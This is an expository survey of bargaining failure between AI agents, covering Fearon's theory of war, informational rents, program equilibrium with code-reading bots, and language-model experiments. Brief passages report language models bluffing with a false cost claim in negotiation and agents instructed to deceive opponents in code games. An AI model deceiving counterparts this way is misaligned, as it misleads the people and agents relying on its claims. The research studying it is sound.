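# Mutual transparency and source-code inspection as a remedy for bargaining failure between AI agents

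## Why uncertainty makes bargaining fail, and what inspection could reveal

A bargaining failure is an outcome, such as a war, a lawsuit or a missed trade, that every party likes less than some deal they could have made. One common source is private information. Each party knows its own strength, costs and needs but has to guess the other's, and a wrong guess can start a fight over a dispute that both would otherwise have settled. Human negotiators have few ways to prove what they know about themselves, but AI agents may have more, because software can in principle let the other side inspect its code, its records or a copy of itself. Under mutual transparency, each agent can inspect and verify the other's policy (the rule that determines what it does in each situation), private information, or both. The main questions are whether inspection would remove the conflicts that uncertainty causes,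 and whether it could do so without giving one side a better deal at the other's expense.

"Bargaining" has a broad meaning in this field. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses the term for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. Its examples include dividing computing power among stakeholders, reaching legal settlements, and deciding what goes into the document specifying how a jointly trained successor AI should behave.

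### Fearon's puzzle

Most of the theory comes from the study of war between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting is costly. Suppose two people must divide $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20. Each wins half the time, and the winner takes everything. Each person then expects $30 from fighting. This is their reservation value, the worst deal they would accept, because it equals what they expect if there is no deal. Any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each, is better for both than fighting.

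The same holds in general. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of fighting to A and B, all measured as shares of the prize. A accepts any share above p − c_A, and B accepts any deal that gives A less than p + c_B. The range of deals that both accept therefore has width c_A + c_B, which is also the surplus, the parties' combined gain from a deal compared with no deal. Fearon had to assume that there is one true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided finely, with side payments if necessary. None of these assumptions is very demanding, so it is puzzling that rational parties ever fight.

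A common explanation is that both sides expect to win. If each side in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could satisfy them both. But two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so a lasting disagreement has to come from something one of them knows and the other does not. Each should also realise that its estimate leaves out what the other knows, and both would gain by sharing their information. Fearon therefore argued that a lack of information explains little by itself, and that the cause of war must be "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure".

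### A worked example

A and B divide 100 units, and conflict costs each of them 10. A does not know B's type (its private information), which here is B's strength. If B is weak, B expects 20 from conflict and A expects 60. If B is strong, B expects 60 and A expects 20. (These numbers fit a fight in which the winner takes all 100, a weak B wins three times in ten, and a strong B wins seven times in ten.) A makes one final offer. B accepts if the offer is at least as much as it expects from conflict, and otherwise fights.

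| | Conflict | A offers 20 | A offers 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak B | A 60, B 20 | B accepts: A 80, B 20 | B accepts: A 40, B 60 |
| Strong B | A 20, B 60 | B fights: A 20, B 60 | B accepts: A 40, B 60 |

Only the offers 20 and 60 deserve A's attention. Anything below 20 provokes both types, anything between 20 and 60 overpays a weak B and still fails to satisfy a strong one, and anything above 60 is a gift. Write q for the chance that B is strong. Offering 60 gives A a certain 40. Offering 20 gives A 80 when B is weak and 20 when B is strong, which averages 80 − 60q. The low offer is better for A whenever 80 − 60q exceeds 40, that is, whenever q is below 2/3. Above 2/3, A offers 60 and there is peace. (At exactly 2/3 the two offers are worth the same to A.)

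With q at one half, A expects 50 from the low offer and 40 from the high one, so it makes the low offer. Half the time this leads to a fight that destroys 20 units. The low offer is still A's best choice given what it knows, even though A and a strong B would both have preferred a 70–30 split in B's favor to fighting. Fearon proved a more general version in which B's costs can take any value along a continuum. If A's own costs are small enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

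### Why asking does not help

A cannot learn how strong B is by asking. If a weak B expected an offer of 20 for telling the truth and 60 for claiming to be strong, it would claim to be strong. A strong B would truthfully say the same, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon showed that when B can first announce anything it likes without penalty, A makes the same demand whatever B says, in every equilibrium where A does not choose at random, and the risk of war does not change. In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and the German secretary of state dismissed the warnings as "blustering". Language models can bluff too. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between two of them that contains a false claim about costs.

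States can make their claims believable through actions such as mobilising troops or staking a leader's reputation on a threat. These actions work because they are expensive or dangerous enough that a weak state would hesitate to copy them. So the usual human remedy for uncertainty uses up part of the surplus it is meant to save, and may lead to war.

The final offer is of course only one way to bargain. Perhaps several rounds of offers, sealed bids or a clever mediator would do better. The best-known result on this point concerns trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with one object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows only its own valuation. The two valuations are independent, each has positive probability density over its whole interval, and the two intervals overlap. Both parties are risk neutral and no outsider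 adds money. Under these conditions no procedure can do all three of the following:

- make honest reporting each side's best choice (incentive compatibility, which means that no party gains by misreporting its type);
- give every type of buyer and seller an expected gain of at least zero from taking part;
- transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The theorem covers every bargaining procedure because of an argument known as the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, however elaborate, one could build a machine that takes each party's reported type, computes how that type would have haggled, and outputs the result. If a party could gain by lying to the machine, it could also have gained in the original haggling by behaving like a different type, so the original haggling would not have been in equilibrium. Every procedure is therefore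 equivalent to some machine to which the parties report honestly, and a proof about all such machines applies to all procedures.

Bargaining fails because trade doesn't create enough value to pay both agents for honesty. A seller who values the object at 0.2 can claim to value it at 0.5 and collect more in the sales that still go through. To keep that seller honest, the procedure has to leave it at least as much as the lie would earn, and the buyer needs a similar payment. Suppose both valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, and trade takes place whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Each side must then receive 1/6 on average, or 1/3 together, but the trades create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the rest. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that without this subsidy, the best available rule allows trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's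 by at least 1/4. That rule loses seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so it preserves about 84 percent of the possible gain.

The theorem does not cover the 100-unit example, where B has only two types. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave a two-value case in which it does not hold. The seller values the object at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3, each with equal chance, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) gives the relevant result for conflict, allowing for a finite number of types, and its reasoning applies to the example. If a procedure never ends in conflict, all types of B must expect the same share from it, since otherwise the type with the smaller share would imitate the type with the larger one. A strong B insists on 60, so every B gets at least 60 and A gets at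 most 40. But A can expect 60 − 40q from fighting a B of unknown strength. This exceeds 40 whenever q is below one half, so no procedure can guarantee peace in that range. When q is between one half and two thirds, a fixed split of 60 for B and 40 for A would guarantee peace. A would take that split over certain conflict, but an A with the right to make the final offer prefers to risk conflict.

The danger is greatest when B is probably weak, because A then has good reason to expect to win, and a strong B cannot persuade A otherwise.

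The risk of bargaining failure also depends on what the hidden fact is about. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* compares uncertainty about costs with uncertainty about strength when either side can walk away at any stage, as sovereign states can. If both sides agree on the odds of victory and only their costs are private, dividing the prize according to those odds gives each side more than it would expect from fighting, whatever its costs, so some procedures always avoid war. If strength is private and the costs of war are low, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war. B's secret in the 100-unit example is of the second kind, because it changes what both A and B would get from a fight.

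All these impossibility results assume that any type can pass itself off as any other. Verified inspection would remove that assumption. A weak B that had to open its records could not present those of a strong B, so A would offer 20 to a weak B and 60 to a strong one, without any fighting. Inspection could therefore succeed where talk fails, but the theorems do not show that B would agree to it. B might refuse because revealing some facts about its strength would make it weaker, as in Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought Japan far too weak to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even, based on good intelligence and a plan to attack at once. The Japanese government was willing to compromise and might have got better terms by proving that its chances were that good, but explaining how it meant to win would have made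 winning less likely.

### Which conflicts come from uncertainty

Private information is one of several causes of conflict, and inspection affects each of them differently. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on Fearon and identifies three main reasons why agents that maximise expected utility can end up with an outcome they all like less than another possible one.

The first is private information together with a lack of ability or incentive to disclose it, as in the 100-unit example.

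The next cause is the inability to commit to a peaceful settlement. The parties may know everything about each other's strength and still fight, because one of them would have reason to break the deal later. Fearon's cases include a declining state that attacks a rising one now because the rising state cannot bind itself to act with restraint once it is strong. Another is the advantage of striking first. If the prize is worth 100, fighting costs each side 10, and attacking first instead of second raises A's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, every split leaves at least one side with a motive to attack.

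The third cause is miscoordination. Peaceful solutions exist and the parties could keep to them, but each party acts on a different one, for instance by committing to a demand that turns out to be incompatible with the other's.

Clifton's full list also includes prizes that the parties can neither divide nor raffle, equilibria that are bad for everyone but in which the agents remain stuck, and the fear of meeting a counterpart that punishes cooperators. The argument that nothing plausible is missing from the list is informal. The indivisible prize is probably the least worrying entry. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) borrowed an answer from the political scientist Robert Powell. If two countries agree on the odds of a war, perhaps because they both trust a simulator, they can use the simulator to draw a winner at those odds instead of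 fighting. The loser must then honour the draw, so the problem becomes one of commitment rather than indivisibility.

### Type and policy

An agent's type is what it has and wants, and its policy is what it will do. Inspection may reveal either one without the other.

In the 100-unit example, A already knows B's policy, which is to accept any offer at or above its reservation value. Suppose A reads B's source code and finds exactly this rule, with the reservation value kept in a separate private file. A has learned nothing new, so it still offers 20 when q is below 2/3, and at q = 1/2 that offer still leads to a fight half the time.

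Now suppose A has verified that B is weak but has not seen its code. B may have installed a program that refuses any offer below 35, hoping that A would give way. A offers 20, expecting a weak B to accept, and the resulting conflict leaves A with 60 and B with 20. If A had read the program first, it could have offered 35 and kept 65, and both would have been better off than in the conflict. B would also have got 15 more than a weak B without such a program, so reading a policy can change the terms of a deal. DiGiovanni modelled bargaining between AI agents in this way. The agents in the model have no private information in Fearon's sense, but until both have committed to a single program and each knows the other's choice, neither can be sure what the other will do.

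Real programs may not separate policy from type so neatly. If B's code contains the number 20, anyone who reads the policy also learns the type, so a B that meant to prove only that it keeps its promises also reveals to A how little it would accept.

Revealing an agent's type addresses the first of Clifton's causes, and revealing its policy addresses the second, because a promise is more credible when the other side can read the rule the agent will follow. Policy inspection may also help with miscoordination if it happens before the agents commit to their demands.

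### What a transfer of bargaining power would be

Bargaining power is a party's ability to obtain a favourable division. Judging whether inspection transfers this power requires a baseline, and the natural one is the opaque case, which is the same bargaining situation without inspection. At least two tests against this baseline are possible.

The weaker test is whether any type ends up worse off than in the opaque case. It is applied to each type separately because an average over weak and strong Bs could hide a loss to one of them. Take q = 1/2. Without inspection, a weak B gets 20 and A gets 80, while a strong B fights for 60 and leaves A with 20. With inspection, a weak B still gets 20, but a strong B is offered 60 and accepts, leaving A with 40. No type is worse off, and A gains the 20 units that the fight would have destroyed. When q is above 2/3, however, a weak B gets 60 without inspection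 and only 20 with it. It loses its informational rent, the extra payoff a party gets because the other side does not know its type.

Under a stricter test, it also matters who receives the recovered surplus. At q = 1/2 all 20 units go to A. This seems to result from A's right to make the final offer rather than from inspection, since whoever has that right takes everything above the other's reservation value. If a strong B could prove its strength and make the final offer itself, it would keep 80 and leave A 20. But the division still affects whether B will agree to be inspected. A strong B that gets 60 with or without inspection has no reason to agree, and the smallest burden or risk of disclosure would make it refuse. If the two sides shared the 20 units equally, B would get 70 and A 30, the same as their average results from a lottery at the true odds of the fight, and both would gain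 from inspection.

Researchers also define the phrase in terms of demands instead of payoffs. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Such a change preserves bargaining power, in that agenda's sense, if each party makes the same demands as before. Demands matter because higher ones make conflict more likely and lower ones make a party easier to exploit. Plain disclosure does not meet this standard even where it hurts nobody. At q = 1/2, for example, A demands 80 from every B it cannot inspect but only 40 from a B it knows to be strong. An agreement to keep the original demands and replace any resulting fight with a simulated one would meet the standard.

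DiGiovanni's standard has the advantage of not requiring the parties to agree on a fair split. The stricter of the two payoff tests does require some agreement of this kind, because a strong B could get anything from 60 to 80 of the 100 units without a fight, and nobody can tell which of these divisions leaves bargaining power unchanged without first choosing a rule for sharing the surplus.

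## Agreements between programs that read each other's code

Letting agents read each other's policies can prevent surprises. It also allows a policy to respond to what it reads, for example by keeping a promise only if the other side's policy keeps a matching one. Game theorists model this as a game in which each player writes a program that receives the other programs' source code and then picks an action for its author.

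The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where nothing is hidden but rational players still reach an outcome that both dislike. Two players simultaneously make a single choice to cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one unit more than cooperating. Both players therefore defect and get 0, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. This happens because they cannot commit to cooperating, which each would promise to do if the promise bound them both.

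### Cooperating only with an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) proposed a very short program for this game. The program compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects, and no one can get more than 0 against a defector. Switching therefore lowers the player's payoff by at least 2. The pair is a program equilibrium, a set of programs that can read each other and from which no player gains by submitting a different program. Formally, U_i(p_i′, p_−i) ≤ U_i(p_i, p_−i) for every player i and every alternative program p_i′, where U_i is player i's expected payoff, p_i is its program and p_−i is everyone else's programs.

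In the ordinary game, a player who switches to defection still benefits from the other's cooperation. When programs can read each other's code, switching also changes the other side's action, which removes the temptation to defect.

Two commitments that each depend on the other's action can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to match the other's action, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting, so the promises don't determine the outcome. Programs that respond to each other's text instead of each other's actions avoid these problems, because both texts exist before either program runs.

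Tennenholtz's program cooperates with almost no other program. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. If two developers wrote the same program but named one variable differently, their programs would defect against each other. A list of approved partners would help a little, but someone would have to draw it up in advance. Agents from different companies will rarely run identical code, so a remedy for bargaining failure between them has to test what the other program does.

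### Proving that the other program cooperates

One such test is a mathematical proof. Barasz and colleagues describe a program, FairBot, that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The proofs use the axioms of ordinary arithmetic, which suffice because one can encode programs and proofs as numbers. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

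The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. For any statement S, if a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then it can prove S itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that conditional for every S, although one would expect it to. It can do so only for those S that it can also prove outright.

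Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then there is also a proof that each FairBot cooperates with the other.
2. Each FairBot is searching for just such a proof about the other, so it finds one and cooperates.
3. Hence, if S has a proof, S is true. This reasoning relies only on what the two programs' code does, so the formal system can reproduce it.
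4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. The proof exists, both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

These steps do not require the two programs to have identical source code. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different formal systems.

The outcome depends on what a program does when its search for a proof fails. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found that some pairs of these programs cooperate where one would expect defection, and vice versa. Their DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a FairBot with a limit on the length of proof it considers. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though they cooperate by default, because Löb's theorem lets each prove that the other defects.

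*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when a DupocBot meets a CupodBot, using a computer-checked proof. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must play opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1.

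The limit on proof length matters because real programs cannot search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. Two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is large enough, even though the proof would seem to need a description of a search for a proof about another search, and so on without end.

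This is still far from a practical negotiating tool. Checking every proof up to a useful length would take far too much computation, so Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what their programs do instead of running them. A limited search may also fail to recognize a partner that would cooperate. In their example, a program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot only because its search finds no such proof. To predict that cooperation, DupocBot would need a short proof that another search of the same size fails, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists.

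FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it misses the payoff of 3 it would get by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get that payoff. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots but defects against unconditional cooperators. Mutual code reading therefore does not protect an agent whose code shows that it will concede whatever happens.

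### Simulating the other program

Running the other program is simpler than proving theorems about it, but two programs that simulate each other never finish, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) gives a simple solution. With a small probability ε, its program cooperates without examining the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result.

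When two of these programs meet, each simulation in the chain has a probability ε of being the last. At ε = 0.05 the chain is 20 runs long on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

To see why deviating does not pay, suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with Oesterheld's program with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs above, a player gains 3 whenever the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, so the deviating player expects

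3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p.

For any ε below 2/3, this rises with p to a maximum of 2 at p = 1. A program that always defects would get only 3ε, or 0.15 at ε = 0.05.

The following table compares the four programs.

| | Exact copy of itself | Same program, rewritten | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | Both cooperate | Both defect | Exploits it | Both defect |
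| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Exploits it | Both defect |
| Oesterheld's program | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Defects, except with probability ε |

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that Oesterheld's simulation-based program does not generally extend to three or more players and sustains only some of the possible agreements between two. They designed a more general version that sustains many more, especially if the programs can all see the same random numbers. They also proved that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can sustain all the agreements that Tennenholtz's method allows.

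### Which deals the programs can sustain

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious agreement, bargaining problems have many, and Tennenholtz's method works for nearly all of them. Each player's program specifies an action for every player and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program. If the text of all the programs matches, they carry out the agreed actions. If one player deviates, the others' programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. Nobody gains by deviating as long as the agreement gives each player at least that payoff. Game theorists call such an agreement individually rational, and they call results of this type folk theorems, after similar results for repeated games.

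Tennenholtz's theorem covers payoffs that the players can reach by randomising separately. Kalai and colleagues extended it to joint lotteries in two-player games, which covers every feasible, individually rational pair of payoffs. They illustrate the difference with a game in which each player either fights or relinquishes. If both fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, both get 0. Each player can guarantee at least 2 by fighting, and no single outcome gives both players more than 2, but tossing a coin to decide who relinquishes gives each an expected payoff of 5.

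The players can run such a lottery without a referee. Each submits the name of a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action, which here is to fight. If both name the same lottery, a fixed rule adds the two numbers, drops the whole part of the sum, and uses the remainder to draw the outcome. If one player picks its number at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other picks, so the other cannot rig the draw. If the players name different lotteries, both fight. The players can sustain the equal lottery this way, as well as one that gives the first player 2 and the second 8, its reverse, and every lottery in between.

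Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, found a similarly broad range of outcomes with a different construction. They let players condition directly on each other's actions, and they assign the worst possible payoff to incompatible promises. In two-player games, the players can sustain any outcome that gives both at least what they could guarantee themselves.

In the earlier division of 100 units, suppose A knows that B is weak, so conflict would give A 60 and B 20. Assume also that fighting is the worst either can do to the other. If both submit a program that names a split of 70 for A and 30 for B and fights any program that does not name the same split, the result is an equilibrium, because every alternative leads to a fight. The same is true of every division that gives A between 60 and 80, such as 61 and 39 or 79 and 21. It is also an equilibrium for both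 to submit programs that always fight.

Reading code therefore makes agreement possible but does not determine its terms. If A's program demands 78 for A and B's program demands 35 for B, they still fight, even if each can read the other perfectly. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a huge stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They expect that talking beforehand would usually be enough for the two to pick the same contract. That seems right when the parties mainly want to close the deal, but they may also disagree about which contract to sign, and full knowledge does not remove that conflict.

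The theorem also leaves open who gains from inspection. When A had the right to make a final offer, it could take 80 from a B it knew to be weak. If both sides instead submit programs at the same time, A might get 80 or 60, so B could gain up to 20 units from the change or nothing. The outcome depends on what the players expect of each other, which being able to read code does not determine.

### How much must be visible

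In the models so far, each program sees the other's complete code. Few developers would agree to that, and an agent may be able to observe only part of its counterpart. Duclaux and colleagues describe an earlier model by Oesterheld and others (2023) in which each program sees only a number measuring how similar the two programs are, and uses it to choose its action or the probability of each action. Tennenholtz's program is roughly the extreme case, since it cooperates only when the similarity is perfect. A looser rule could tolerate small differences, as long as a program cannot be changed to defect and still score as similar.

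Duclaux and colleagues made this condition precise. In their model, each program receives a probability for every program its opponent might be. These probabilities depend on the opponent's actual program but may not identify it. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it could always replace its submitted program with one that looks the same to the other player and takes any action the player chooses. If both players have undetectable deviations, the game has the same pure-equilibrium outcomes as it would without inspection. A pure equilibrium is one in which players do not choose their programs at random.

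To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium and one player replaces its program with a lookalike that plays the best reply to the other program's action. The other program receives the same information as before, so it acts as before. If the replacement raised the player's payoff, the original pair could not have been an equilibrium. Each player must therefore already be making its best reply, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. If only one player can deviate undetectably, the same reasoning shows that this player defects.

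Seeing part of a program's code is useful only if that part constrains the program's behaviour. An agent could publish 99 percent of its code and prove nothing if the remaining one percent can override the rest. Testing has the same weakness, because if A learns about B only through test cases, B can behave differently in every other case. The tests deter B from doing so only if B cannot distinguish them from the real negotiation.

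Duclaux and colleagues used computation to study the cases between full visibility and none. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the two unconditional ones, with the same payoffs as in the table above. Under full visibility they found three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, which contains a single equilibrium, the players choose among three programs at random, cooperate with each other 11 times in 18, and get 1.5 each. In the third, both players always defect and get 0. Every fully cooperative equilibrium gives DupocBot a probability of at least 1/9. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common, and every population they tried ended in full cooperation.

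The researchers then gave programs imperfect signals of their opponents' identity, based either on how differently two programs behave or on how differently their code is written. They measured visibility as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. A program cooperated only if it assigned at least a set probability, called its caution, to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. Cooperation appeared abruptly as visibility rose. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a visibility of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for signals based on the code. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full visibility.

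Partial visibility may therefore be enough for cooperation, but the thresholds have little relevance beyond these eight programs. They also depend on an assumption about whether a search's failure has a short proof, which is an unsolved question. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still occurs at high visibility but no longer begins at a single threshold. Programs that cooperate based on a probable belief lose DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation. Because the game has only one cooperative outcome, the results do not show how partial visibility would affect the division of a surplus.

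### Language models as readers and writers of code

Programs have historically been poor at analysing arbitrary code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored it and played at random. Language models can read code much as a human programmer would, without needing a proof.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, was right about 87.6 percent of the original programs. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless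 strings, its accuracy fell only to 84.2 percent, so it was mostly following the logic rather than the names. Models were worse at predicting programs that act partly at random. Current models would probably do better than these 2025 models, but an error rate of one in eight would still be serious for an agent that starts a conflict whenever it misreads a cooperative counterpart.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. At each stage, both agents saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one, and the new programs then played ten rounds with access to each other's code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game,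 in which players move around a grid, gain a point for each coin they take of their own colour, and lose two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

All three kinds of agent did best against the agents instructed not to deceive or exploit. Those agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. In a simulation of long-run competition, pure payoff maximisers took over the population in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

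The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the history of play. It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from reading code, because all the agents in these pairings could see it and tit for tat can sustain cooperation in repeated games without code inspection. In a single high-stakes negotiation, the agents would have no history of play to rely on.

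Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read one agent's program and write the best response to it, then revise that response using test results and payoffs. The two agents took turns, and they quickly reached the best outcome in three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff, including one where each player could lose 30 if their actions didn't match. In a foraging task that required two agents to collect food together, performance was unstable and got worse in the later stages. The model reads the other agent's program while writing a response, but the final programs do not read each other when they run. The agents' interests never conflicted, so the experiment does not show how reading code affects the division of gains.

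Glass used plain-language descriptions of strategies instead of code. In his game one player, the dictator, sees a description of the other player's strategy and then either splits a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both descriptions and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies played each other in both roles. The seven that set conditions on sharing took the top seven places, followed by "always share" and then "always take". The payoffs favoured this result, because with a sum of 60, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. But Glass reports that conditional strategies also did well under a wide range of other values.

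The strategies in second and third place refused to cooperate with each other. One punished any player that was generous to exploiters, including unconditional cooperators. The other treated each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator, so it punished the first. Each scored about 4.1 from their two encounters, when sharing would have given each 6.9. Both strategies were cooperative and fully visible to each other, but their standards for who deserves cooperation were incompatible.

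### When payoffs are private

All of these theorems assume that the players know each other's payoffs. In Tennenholtz's program, the punishment has to hold a deviating player to the lowest payoff the others can force on it, and the agreement has to give each player at least that payoff. A player who does not know what the other side expects to get from a fight cannot calculate the punishment or the minimum the agreement must offer.

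Kalai and colleagues discuss private information only briefly, with a game about buried treasure. The treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places. Two players live at different places among the three, and each knows whether the treasure is at her own home. Digging it up takes both players, but they cannot talk and must choose simultaneously where to go. If they choose without devices, they can find it at most two-thirds of the time. If each can send a device that responds to the other's device, they always succeed. A player with the treasure at home sends a stubborn device that stays there, and a player without it sends a flexible one that goes wherever a stubborn device stays. Two flexible devices go to the third place.

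The choice of device thus reveals what each player knows. But these players want the same thing and have no reason to mislead each other, unlike a weak B in the 100-unit example. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the failures private information causes had received little attention in work on program equilibrium. They let programs disclose types as well.

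Without such disclosure, a weak B can bluff in code as it can in words. Suppose there is a 1/4 chance that B is strong, and B submits a program that fights unless it gets 60. Either type could submit the same program, so A cannot tell from it which type it faces. A gets 40 if it gives way and 50 on average if it refuses, so it does better to refuse. A strong B then fights, even though each side has read all of the other's code.

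## What a party loses when its reservation value is revealed

A could avoid that fight if it could both read B's code and verify B's strength. But proof of B's strength also reveals B's reservation value, and some types of B do better when A has to guess that value.

### Where informational rents come from

A type's informational rent is its payoff in the opaque case minus what it would get from the same bargaining procedure if the other side knew its type. If A makes the final offer in the 100-unit example and knows B's type, it offers only B's reservation value (20 if weak, 60 if strong), so B's rent is anything it gets above that value in the opaque case.

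When the chance q that B is strong is above 2/3, A offers 60 to every B, which gives a weak B a rent of 40 and a strong B none. A would prefer to offer 60 only to strong Bs, but a weak B can accept any offer meant for a strong one. When q is below 2/3, A offers 20 and neither type earns a rent. Weak Bs therefore benefit from A's ignorance only if strong Bs are common enough that A would rather offer 60 to everyone than risk a fight.

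The table shows average payoffs when A makes the final offer.

| | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | A 50, B 40, conflict half the time | A 60, B 40, no conflict |
| q = 0.8 | A 40, B 60, no conflict | A 48, B 52, no conflict |

At q = 0.5, the parties would fight half the time without inspection, and each fight would destroy 20 units. Inspection prevents these fights, which saves 10 units on average. A receives the whole gain because each type of B gets its reservation value with or without inspection.

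At q = 0.8, A already offers 60 to everyone, so inspection has no conflict to remove. It raises A's average payoff from 40 to 48 and lowers B's from 60 to 52. The 8 units come entirely from the weak type, a fifth of all Bs, whose payoff falls from 60 to 20.

The same inspection can therefore be a pure gain in efficiency or a pure transfer, depending on what A believed beforehand, and the two cannot be distinguished by the size of A's gain alone. A gains 20q when q is below 2/3 and 40(1 − q) when q is above it, so its gain is about 13 units just to either side of the threshold. That gain comes entirely from avoided fights when q is just below 2/3, and entirely from weak Bs when q is just above it.

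### How the loss depends on who makes the offers

An informed party that can only accept or reject a final offer has the most to lose by revealing its type. Glode, Opp and Zhang point out in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (2018) that such a party's private information is its only source of profit, so full disclosure leaves it with no more than its reservation value.

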